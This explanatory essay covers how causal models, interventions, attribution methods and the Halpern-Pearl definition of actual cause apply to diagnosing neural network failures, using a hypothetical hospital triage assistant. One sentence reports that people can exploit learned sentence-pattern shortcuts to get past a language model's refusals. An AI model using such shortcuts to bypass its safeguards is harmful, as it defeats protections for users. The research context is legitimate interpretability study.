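# Identifying the causes of neural network failures: what causal models and interpretability can and cannot settle

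## What does it mean to identify the cause of a neural network's failure?

Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and no programmer writes the resulting rules. When a network gives a wrong or harmful output, investigators usually cannot trace it to a faulty line of code. Many factors were present at the time, including the wording of the request, the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation, and the millions of intermediate values, called activations, that the network computed while producing its answer. Identifying the cause means separating the factors that helped produce the failure from those that were merely present.

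Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists developed a mathematical theory for questions of this kind, mostly with medicine, law and economics in mind. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, have since borrowed much of it.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model, the theory's basic object, is a set of variables with an equation for each dependent one, giving the value it takes when the others are set. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) uses a forest fire as its running example. L is 1 if lightning strikes, ML is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If either event is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, ML), where "max" picks the larger value. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. Setting L and ML determines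 F, but starting a fire in some third way does not make L equal 1.

Factors outside the model determine the values of L and ML. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) assigns probabilities to these factors, so that the same equations also give how often each outcome occurs.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The model is causal, and not just a summary of correlations, because its equations describe what happens under interventions. For example, low air pressure is correlated with a low barometer reading, but forcing the needle down does not change the air pressure. The equations must therefore make the reading depend on the pressure, and not the reverse.

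Once a modeller has chosen the variables, the equations are a matter of fact that experiments can in principle check. The choice of variables is less constrained. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a traffic engineer may attribute a car accident to the road design, a sociologist to the pub near the highway, and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable but belongs to a model with different variables.

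### General causes and actual causes

A causal claim can describe a general pattern or a particular case. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of the first kind and "The drought caused the famine" as an example of the second, which philosophers call token, singular or actual causation. For a neural network, "this phrasing tends to cause errors" is a general claim, while "this phrasing caused this error" is about a particular case.

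An actual cause is a factor that produced the particular outcome under investigation. A general cause of errors may not be the actual cause of a particular error. Suppose a certain phrasing raises a network's error rate from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. The phrasing is a general cause of errors, but about two in every ten errors that follow it would probably have happened anyway, and we cannot tell from evidence about rates which two.

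Structural equations fall on the general side of this distinction. Halpern and Hitchcock stress that F = max(L, ML) holds whether or not there was a fire, so no one can determine what started a fire from the equation alone. An investigator also has to know what actually happened, and even that may not be enough.

### A missed emergency

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI assistant to read patients' messages and escalate emergencies to a nurse. One evening a patient describes the signs of a heart attack, and the assistant sends a polite reply but doesn't escalate the message. We write this failure as Z = 1.

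Investigators find that the network's internal alarm, a pattern of activations that normally switches on when a message describes an emergency, stayed off this time (X = 1). They also find that the operator's instructions told the assistant to suppress escalations that evening because the nurses were overloaded (Y = 1). They then test other emergencies with the alarm on or off and the instruction present or absent. The assistant escalates only when the alarm is on and the instruction is absent. The rule Z = max(X, Y) fits all its behaviour and has the same form as the rule for the forest fire.

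The natural first test for which factor caused the failure is the but-for test, the one courts most often use in injury cases. It counts a factor as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Switching the alarm on while keeping the instruction gives Z = max(0, 1) = 1, and removing the instruction while keeping the alarm silent gives Z = max(1, 0) = 1. Neither factor passes the test, although changing both prevents the failure. It would be strange to conclude that nothing caused the failure, and philosophers have written more elaborate definitions of an actual cause with cases like this in mind.

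In general, a silent alarm and a suppressing instruction each cause missed emergencies, and the hospital should fix both. It is harder to say which caused the failure for this patient. The answer matters in practice because the developer trained the alarm, the hospital wrote the instruction, and each can truthfully say that fixing its own part would not have saved the patient. The rule and the three values are compatible with the cause being the silent alarm, the instruction, or both.

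The alarm belongs on the list even if silence is not an event. In a structural causal model, silence is one value of a variable like any other, and turning the alarm on changes the outcome whenever the instruction is absent. An engineer can therefore largely set aside the philosophical dispute over whether absences can be causes. David Armstrong thought that only positive factors drive what happens. Others take causes to be facts, and somebody's failure to water a plant is as much a fact as the plant's death.

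### When the evidence leaves several answers

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, or one class of equivalent answers.

Suppose the hospital records only the total delay before each reply, and this averages 10 seconds. The delay is the sum of *a*, the time a message waits in a queue, and *b*, the time the network spends computing. The records are consistent with *a* = 4 and *b* = 6, but also with *a* = 7 and *b* = 3. Another million records would give a more precise average but wouldn't help the hospital choose between these pairs, because every pair with the same sum predicts the same data. All the pairs that sum to 10 form an equivalence class, the set of explanations that can't be distinguished using the available evidence. Only the sum is identifiable from these records. To find *a* and *b*, the hospital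 needs a different measurement, such as a timer on the computation alone, or an assumption it can defend.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to state, with each claim, which quantity the study is meant to estimate and which hypotheses their interventions on the network cannot distinguish. In the triage case, the evidence so far does not distinguish between the candidate verdicts on the alarm and the instruction.

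### Three levels of causal question

Whether evidence can settle a question depends partly on the kind of question. The usual classification comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguishes three levels.

| Level | Activity | Pearl's example | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Do missed emergencies go together with a silent alarm? |
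| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | How often would the assistant miss emergencies if engineers forced the alarm on? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would the assistant have escalated this message had the alarm sounded? |

The first level concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where we observe x. The second concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when we set x by intervention. The third concerns what y would have been under a different x, given what actually happened. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

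Bareinboim and colleagues show how badly the first level can mislead about the second. In their invented population, a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant people develop a certain symptom, and physicians prescribe a drug mostly to people with that symptom. Of the people who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But 25 per cent would survive if everybody were given the drug and 40 per cent if nobody were, so the drug harms people on average. It looks effective because most of the people who take it are resistant.

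A randomised trial would expose that mistake, but trials can't always settle whether a treatment caused a particular patient's death. In another example from the same chapter, each patient's outcome depends on a hidden coin toss U, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. X = 1 means treatment and Y = 1 means recovery. In the first model, the treatment does nothing and patients recover on heads (Y = U). In the second, treated patients recover on heads and untreated patients on tails (Y = XU + (1 − X)(1 − U)). In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so neither hospital records nor randomised trials of any size can distinguish the models. But they disagree about a patient who was treated and died, for whom the coin must have landed tails. In the first model, this patient would have died anyway, and in the second, the patient would have lived without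 the treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, the lower levels of the causal hierarchy leave some questions at the higher levels open. Exceptions exist, for instance where the relationships are deterministic, but the chance of drawing one at random is zero.

Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to networks, using refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the network will refuse, that layer contains information about refusal, but the network may not use it. If changing those activations changes how often the network refuses, the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts, but this does not show that it is *the* refusal mechanism. If a particular change would have produced a refusal for one harmful prompt that got past the safeguards, that does not establish what the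 change would do for another prompt. They also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it is better taken as a sign of loose wording than as a count of false findings.

Counterfactual knowledge, the third level, does not settle the triage case, however. From the rule Z = max(X, Y), the investigators can answer no to the counterfactual question in the table, because the instruction would have kept the assistant quiet even if the alarm had sounded. They can also use the rule to answer every other counterfactual question about those three variables, but they still cannot name the actual cause. Another experiment on the same three variables would therefore not help.

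### Why networks are an unusual case

In medicine the third level is out of reach because nobody can take patients who received a drug and re-run their treatment without it. But anyone who has a neural network's weights can read all of them and reproduce a run by using the same message and random seed. They can also repeat the run with a single activation changed, which is the basis of techniques such as activation patching.

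Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this to a neuroscientist's dream of recording and altering any part of a living brain at will. They note that only the amount of computation required limits such access to networks. A network is a structural causal model with nothing hidden. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and its equations are the arithmetic operations that connect them. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that anyone who has the full equations can calculate the answers at all three levels.

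A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes it as something of a paradox that we can trace every operation in a network and still not know whether it is safe to deploy. The hospital asked about an alarm and an instruction, not about activation number 4,096 in layer 20. Those terms belong to a much smaller description that somebody has to map onto the network's arithmetic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines the two separately. The computation graph contains all the network's dependencies, and an interpretation is a far smaller causal graph that explains it.

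The doubt is about the smaller graph. The Stanford post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers perfectly. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, or it might start with the last two. Both orders give the same answers, so the answers don't show which one the network uses.

Looking inside the network does not automatically help, because the same system can also be described with different variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that takes two pairs of objects and checks whether both pairs match or both differ. The first description has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second pair does, and a final comparison of the two. The second description keeps the variable for the first pair but computes the final result directly from all four objects, with no variable for the second pair. Each full set of values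 in one description translates exactly into values in the other, but an intervention that is simple in one can be complicated in the other. Changing only the first pair's variable in the first description means rewriting two mechanisms in the second.

Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without further supervision. This is wrong, or at least too strong, for a question about one activation on one prompt, because anyone with the weights can change that activation, re-run the model and read the output. It is much more plausible for a question about refusal or an alarm, because the investigator must first decide which activations stand for the concept and what to hold fixed while changing them.

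The triage investigators made that decision when they called a pattern of activations "the alarm". Another pattern might fit the name equally well, or the alarm's signal might reach the output by a second route that their causal model omits. Either way, Z = max(X, Y) could match the result of every test they ran and still leave out the variable that would show which factor caused the output that evening.

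## When can tests on inputs and outputs separate a cause from a factor that came along with it?

People outside the company that built a network usually cannot see its weights, but they may have logs of its behavior and can often send it their own inputs. From either, they can build an input-output model, a causal model whose only variables are the system's output and features of the input or setting. Whether such a model can separate a cause of a failure from a co-occurring factor, which was present but did not contribute to the failure, depends mostly on whether the two ever vary separately.

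### Reading the logs

Suppose engineers at another hospital with a similar assistant collect 1,000 past messages that all described emergencies. Some patients mentioned poor sleep (feature A), some mentioned anxiety (feature B), and the two usually appeared together. The assistant escalated every message except those that mentioned poor sleep.

| | Anxiety mentioned (B) | Anxiety not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
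| Poor sleep mentioned (A) | 480 messages, all failed | 20 messages, all failed |
| Poor sleep not mentioned | 20 messages, none failed | 480 messages, none failed |

The failure rate is 100 per cent among messages that mention poor sleep and 96 per cent (480 of 500) among messages that mention anxiety. An engineer who checked one feature at a time would suspect both of causing the failures.

Only the 40 messages with one feature but not the other can separate poor sleep from anxiety, because the remaining 960 have both or neither. The assistant failed on every message with poor sleep alone and on none with anxiety alone. Without these mixed cases, at least four rules would fit the log perfectly: the assistant fails on poor sleep, on anxiety, on either, or only on both together. No analysis of the log could then show which rule was right. Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to concepts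 inside language models, arguing that nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without seeing one change while the other stays the same.

Statistical tests of "importance" don't solve this problem. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant" as applied to features. A feature is marginally irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the outcome, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. In the full log, anxiety is marginally relevant but conditionally irrelevant, which is the correct result for a co-occurring factor. Without the mixed cases, however, both anxiety and the true cause would be conditionally irrelevant, because each perfectly predicts the other.

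The mixed cases also distinguish only between A and B, and don't rule out a third factor. If every patient who mentioned poor sleep also used the word "night", the assistant might be reacting to that word, and the engineers would need messages that mention poor sleep without using the word to check.

### Which way do the arrows point?

The log doesn't determine how the two features are related, since anxiety can cause poor sleep and vice versa. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Let A be poor sleep, B anxiety and F failure, and assume that patients mention whatever they suffer from. The graph might then be B → A → F or B ← A → F. Treating patients' anxiety would improve their sleep and so prevent some failures if the first graph is right, but would prevent none if the second is.

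Both graphs imply that the three variables are correlated, and that anxiety carries no further information about failure once we know about sleep. The log has this pattern, so it fits both graphs. Graphs that imply the same statistical independences are called Markov equivalent. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) explains that no statistical test on observed data can tell Markov equivalent graphs apart, even with infinitely many observations.

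Equivalent graphs link the same pairs of variables, regardless of arrow direction, and have the same v-structures (two unlinked variables that both have arrows into a third). *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) uses the criterion that we can reverse an arrow from *v* to *w* without leaving the class exactly when *v* and *w* have the same parents, not counting *v* itself. In B → A → F, nothing points into B and only B points into A, so we can reverse the arrow between them.

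The classes are small when averaged over all possible graphs, with fewer than four members in studies of small graphs. But that average mostly reflects dense graphs, in which roughly half of all pairs of variables are linked. Jahn and colleagues prove that for sparse random graphs, which are closer to what we expect in real applications, the expected size of a class grows exponentially with the number of variables.

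A neural network's output cannot change the message it answers, so we know without statistics that the arrow points from A to F. The remaining ambiguity is about the world that produced the inputs. According to the survey *Causal Structure Learning* (2022), this ambiguity can broadly be resolved either by assuming that the equations have a restricted form or by intervening. Intervening on patients' anxiety would take a clinical trial, but intervening on what the network reads only requires editing the text.

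### Editing the input

An engineer can take a message that mentions both anxiety and sleep, delete the sentence about anxiety and run the assistant again, then restore that sentence, delete the one about sleep and rerun it. This creates messages that mention only one of the two, which the log may lack. With the random seed fixed, comparing the outputs gives the effect of each edit on this model's output for that message, without sampling error.

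An edit to the message can change more than the *concept* being tested, so it does not automatically give the effect of that concept. Deleting a sentence also shortens the message. If the engineer asks a language model to make the message sound less anxious, the rewrite may also fix the spelling and remove the capital letters, and the assistant may be responding to those changes.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the error that results when a rewrite changes more than the intended feature. They studied reward models, which score a language model's responses to guide its training. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a review's score but its first letter should not affect it, so the true effect of beginning with a vowel is about zero. They then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a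 vowel, but it also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which makes it look as if the vowel had lowered the score. The more typos the researchers added, the larger this false effect became.

Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice and compare the first rewrite with the second, which restores the original attribute, so that both texts have had their typos fixed. The review above scored −5.6 again after its second rewrite, and across the dataset the estimated effect stayed near zero regardless of the number of typos. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. When they applied the method to leading reward models, the apparent preference for longer responses shrank so much that they suspect it is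 mainly an artefact of cruder methods.

The proof is about averages over many responses, so it supports a general claim about the reward model. For a single response, the unintended changes in the two rewrites may not cancel, so an investigator who wants the cause of one bad score still has to read the rewrites and judge what else changed.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *LIBERTy* to test whether explanation methods recover the effects of concepts. They control how the texts are generated, so they don't need to edit finished ones. They wrote structural causal models for three tasks: detecting a disease from a forum post, screening CVs, and predicting violence against nurses. Each has at least eight concepts. The researchers draw values for the concepts and pass them to GPT-4o with an author persona and a template, and GPT-4o writes the text with no randomness. To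 produce the counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. The reference effect is the difference between a model's predictions for the two texts.

They made 3,247 such pairs and used them to test explanations of five models. One measure was how often a method put the effects of two concept changes in the right order, and guessing would score about 0.5. The best method, matching, scored 0.74. It finds an existing text that has the changed concept and is otherwise similar. Asking a language model to edit the text scored 0.49. On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, with counterfactuals written by people, language-model edits had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that the edits resembled what a human editor would do rather than what the process behind the texts would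 have produced.

In the CV model, though, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and work experience, so changing the gender changes those too. A screening model that ignored gender but read the education section would still show a "gender effect". The reference effect therefore measures how this applicant would have fared as a man in the invented world. Testing whether the screening model reacts to gender itself requires changing the gender and holding the rest of the CV fixed.

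### Why attribution scores can mislead

Feature attribution is a popular way to avoid this editing. It gives each feature of an input a number that is supposed to measure the feature's contribution to the output. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. They reveal the features one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average those changes over every possible order.

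We have to assume something about the features not yet revealed. One option is to condition on the revealed ones, as a statistician would when predicting. Suppose a message from the log mentions both poor sleep and anxiety. Before any feature is revealed, the chance of failure is 0.50. Revealing anxiety first raises it to 0.96, and revealing anxiety after poor sleep adds nothing, so anxiety gets the average of 0.46 and 0, which is 0.23. Poor sleep gets 0.27 by the same method. Anxiety receives almost half the blame, although the assistant's behaviour does not depend on it.

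Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, proved that a feature can have a non-zero conditional score even if the model does not use it. They used an even simpler case, in which the two features always agree. They recommend drawing the unrevealed features from their overall distribution, regardless of the revealed features' values. Revealing anxiety then leaves the chance of failure at 0.50, so anxiety gets 0 and poor sleep gets the full 0.50.

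This second version runs the model on combinations of inputs that "could never occur in reality" (*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 2026). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement in which Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management for this reason. For finding the cause of a failure, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because the network accepts any combination of inputs and its response to strange ones is a fact about the network. But strange inputs may also trigger behaviour unrelated to the failure under investigation.

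Even the right version of the Shapley method can give scores that don't show how the output responds to a small change in a feature. The usual version, SHAP, and an alternative called Integrated Gradients are both *complete*, which means that the scores for an input add up to the model's output at that input minus its output at a baseline. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the input being explained. The feature's score must then be 0.5, whether the output is rising or falling at that input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that they treat features separately when the model does. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no test based on these scores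 can guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds to a change in a feature near the given input. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to simple models such as linear ones. Bilodeau and colleagues advise investigators to decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model repeatedly, which means returning to tests on edited inputs.

### Computing causes when inputs depend on one another

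*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) replaces scores with Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause. A set of features caused a prediction if changing them would have changed the prediction, possibly while holding some other features at their actual values, and if no smaller set would do. The method needs a causal model, with only yes/no variables, of how the inputs depend on each other. When the method changes a feature, the features downstream change too, unless it holds them fixed.

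In one loan example, a network scores an applicant at 0.66, above the 0.5 threshold for high risk. Changing "high expenses" to "no" lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing only "negative cashflow" would leave the score high, because in the causal model this applicant would then acquire unsecured debt exposure. If the exposure is held at its actual value, changing "negative cashflow" does bring the score below the threshold, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

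Checking every combination becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Strobel and colleagues calculate bounds on the network's output for whole groups of combinations and discard any group in which the prediction cannot change. Their algorithm finds every minimal cause, and in their main benchmark it completed every run with up to 28 variables within three minutes.

They also tried it on a network that flags American households receiving food aid for review. The causal model has 20 variables taken from the federal regulations, and ten of these follow from the other ten. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" is true whenever a household has an elderly member or a disabled one. The flagged households in the test data had 11 distinct profiles. With the dependencies included, the median number of minimal causes per profile was 23. When the researchers treated all 20 inputs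 as independent, the median was 50, and 14.9 per cent of the causes found this way were spurious, because the flag stayed on once the dependent variables were updated to match the change.

"Spurious" here means wrong as an account of the household. Given a form that said "has an elderly member" but not "has an elderly or disabled member", the network would respond as the independent analysis predicts. Janzing and colleagues would count that response as a real effect of the input. An engineer debugging the network should know about this effect, but a caseworker should not mention it when explaining the flag to a family.

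The network was weak, with an accuracy of 62.8 per cent when always guessing the more common answer would give 60.3 per cent. Strobel and colleagues also warn against treating 14.9 per cent as a general estimate. The larger obstacle is the causal model, which they assume as given. Federal regulations supply one for food aid. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), an attribution method, also requires a causal graph over the inputs. In most applications, researchers would have to infer the graph from data, and could expect to identify only its Markov equivalence class. Even with the right graph, someone looking for a single cause could be left with a list of 23.

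### Networks learn from passive data too

If two features, A and B, always occur together in the training data, a network that relies on A and another that relies on B can get identical scores on test data from the same source, and differ only when inputs with only one of the features turn up in use. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. When a network learns to rely on a feature that its developers did not intend, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, they call it shortcut learning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes shortcuts as well documented and cites work from 2019 and 2020.

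Researchers can deliberately build training data in which two factors always occur together. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the researchers trained a model on 4,038 restaurant reviews, using only positive ones that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that didn't. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up. To test it, the researchers held out 4,279 reviews that were either positive without mentioning ambiance or negative and mentioned it.

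Shortcuts also arise without anybody planting them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on sentence patterns that happen to go with particular subject areas, and that people can exploit this to get past a model's refusals. For GPT-4o and Llama 4, the researchers saw performance drop when the pattern and the subject no longer matched. They call it speculative to attribute this drop to the training data, because they could not confirm that the data contained the correlation.

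*UNMASK* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for possible shortcuts in passive data, then tests them with edited inputs. A language model reads batches of training examples and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't necessary for the task, writing each as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Because correlations are used only to choose what to test, a misleading one wastes some effort but isn't enough to label a pattern as a cause. The procedure can still miss a shortcut that the language model never proposes, and its edits can change more than the intended pattern, as in the vowel experiment.

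Underspecification also limits what anyone can say about which feature matters most for a task. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model faithfully, stay the same when developers retrain the model, and rank every feature, because equally good models can rely on the correlated features in opposite orders. They found that rankings for gradient-boosted trees, another kind of learned model, were unstable under retraining with a different random seed in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This is sound advice for describing a dataset or a training procedure, but the average can't explain why a particular model, such as the one in the hospital, failed.

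### When every input has been tried

The food-aid network has 20 yes/no inputs, so its owners could run all 1,048,576 combinations and record the outputs. Nobody can do this for a model that reads free text, but if somebody could, no mixed cases would be missing, and they would know how any change to the input would affect the output.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an imaginary bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright, so only men with good credit get a loan. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have got her the loan, so neither factor passes the but-for test. SHAP splits the blame about evenly between them. But the bank never checked her credit, so it seems clear that she was rejected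 for her gender.

Urbaniak and colleagues get this answer by adding a variable for whether the applicant failed a credit check. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan.

A second bank might check credit first, reject everyone who fails, and only then look at gender. It would also lend only to men with good credit, but it would reject Alice for her credit before checking her gender. An auditor who sent all four kinds of applicant to both banks would get identical answers. The banks differ in whether they looked at Alice's credit score, and that step is neither an input nor an output.

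## Why can one causal model fit two failures with different causes?

The two banks that rejected Alice for different reasons lend to the same people, so one causal model with variables for gender, credit and the decision fits both. Philosophers have collected many similar cases, mostly about broken glass and poisoned coffee. These cases are artificial, but there is little doubt about what happened in them, so a wrong answer about the cause must come from the model or from the rule used to identify causes from it.

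### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the outcome anyway. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes two assassins who put identical lethal doses in a victim's coffee at the same moment. This is a case of overdetermination, because both doses contribute to the death and each would have been enough alone. If we remove either dose, the other still kills the victim, so neither passes the test.

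In preemption, one factor produces the outcome and keeps the other from doing so. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, use a legal example in which two fires advance on a house and fire A destroys it before fire B arrives. The house would have burned down without fire A, so fire A fails the but-for test, although most of us (and many juries) would call it the cause. People can reasonably disagree about the two assassins, but here the but-for test seems to give the wrong answer.

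Preemption can be hard to distinguish from overdetermination. In another of Hitchcock's cases, both assassins poison the coffee and the victim drinks it at noon. One poison kills within an hour and the other takes one to two hours, so the victim is dead by one o'clock, before the slow poison can kill. A detective who analysed the cup would find two lethal doses, just as in the simultaneous case.

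### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl address this by applying the but-for test in an altered situation, which they call a contingency. If lightning and a match both start a forest fire, the fire doesn't depend on the lightning as things stand, but it does under the contingency that nobody dropped the match. Allowing every contingency would wrongly count fire B as a cause of the house burning, because the burning depends on fire B under the contingency that fire A never started. The definition therefore has to exclude contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

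Let X = x be the candidate cause, where X can be one variable or several, and let φ be the outcome. We write [A ← a] φ for "φ would hold if we set A to a", and ¬φ for "φ does not hold". In the version from 2005, X = x is an actual cause of φ, in a given model and situation, if it meets these conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2(a).** We can divide the model's variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find another value x′ for X and some values w for W such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, the outcome depends on X under some contingency.
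- **AC2(b).** [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values. In words, if X keeps its actual value, the outcome still happens when we impose any part of the contingency and return any of the Z variables to their actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

Z contains the variables on the route from the cause to the outcome, and W contains the rest. AC3 rules out causes that include unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

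To test whether the lightning is a cause, we put the match in W and set it to 0. With no lightning and no match there is no fire, which satisfies AC2(a). With lightning and no match there is a fire, which satisfies AC2(b). The lightning is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. The missed emergency at the hospital has the same equation, so the silent alarm and the operator's instruction are both causes under this version.

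### Three versions of the definition

The original 2001 version required AC2(b) to hold only with the whole contingency in place. Mark Hopkins and Pearl then found a case where it gave an arguably wrong answer, and the 2005 version added the requirement about every subset of W. Further counterexamples followed. In response, Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a simpler and stricter rule that lets us freeze other variables at their actual values but not change them. AC2 becomes [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ, where w\* stands for the actual values of W. AC2(b) is no longer needed, because setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. Strobel and colleagues used a test of this form on their loan applicant.

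Under the 2015 version, the lightning alone is not a cause of the fire, because the forest still burns if we remove the lightning and leave the match as it was. We have to change both to prevent the fire, so the pair is the cause, and the lightning and the match are each *part* of a cause. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts. He also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions. For the hospital and the developer, the difference is mostly in wording.

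In other cases the versions disagree about whether a factor contributed at all. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, Jane's dose is a cause of Bob's death, because his death would have depended on it if Julie had given only half a dose. Under the 2015 version, Jane's dose is not part of any cause. Removing Julie's dose is enough to save Bob, so AC3 rules out the two doses together as a cause. If Julie's only alternative were to give half a dose, however, changing her dose alone would not save Bob, so the two doses together would be the cause and Jane's would be part of it.

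Jane did the same thing in both stories, and Dyrkolbotn sees no reason for her status to depend on Julie's options. The complaint is fair and would apply to neural networks too. An investigator could reach a different verdict about some other factor in the failure by comparing an instruction with no instruction rather than with a milder one.

A similar idea in law, the NESS test, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares the three versions with twelve other definitions and concludes that only the 2015 version captures the NESS idea. But Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. Under all three versions, a single factor that passes the but-for test is a cause.

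### Two models of the same broken bottle

In the standard test case for these definitions, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle before Billy's can hit it.

A simple model has three variables: ST is 1 if Suzy throws, BT is 1 if Billy throws, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. The equation is BS = max(ST, BT). This model doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, and the 2005 version counts both as causes. That would be reasonable if the rocks had hit at the same time, but the model is the same whether they did or not.

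Halpern and Hitchcock add SH, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH, which is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is intact. The equations are now:

- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

When both children throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. To test Suzy's throw, we set BT to 0. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, and returning other variables to their actual values makes no difference, so her throw is a cause.

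To test Billy's throw, we set ST to 0. The bottle then shatters if Billy throws and stays intact if he doesn't, which satisfies AC2(a). But AC2(b) also requires the bottle to shatter when we return BH to its actual value of 0. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, nothing breaks the bottle, so the condition fails. No other division of the variables works either, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

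The 2015 version gives the same result more directly. If we freeze BH at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits as long as she throws.

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model of a preemption case can show which factor was the cause only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which one it was. They compare this to evidence in court. If two people shot at the victim from different sides, a lawyer can show whose bullet killed him by pointing to the side on which it entered. The time of death can also show this if one shot would have killed him a few seconds later than the other.

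Adding variables to a model does not always change which events count as causes. If we add a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, the lightning and the match are both still causes. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that the number of routes explains the difference. The three-variable model of the bottle has two routes, one from each throw to the shattering. The five-variable model also has a route from Suzy's throw through SH and BH, which represents her rock stopping Billy's from hitting. They tentatively propose that new variables change which events count as causes only if the variables change the structure of routes in this way, and they leave the exact conditions to future research.

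### Choosing the variable that tells causes apart

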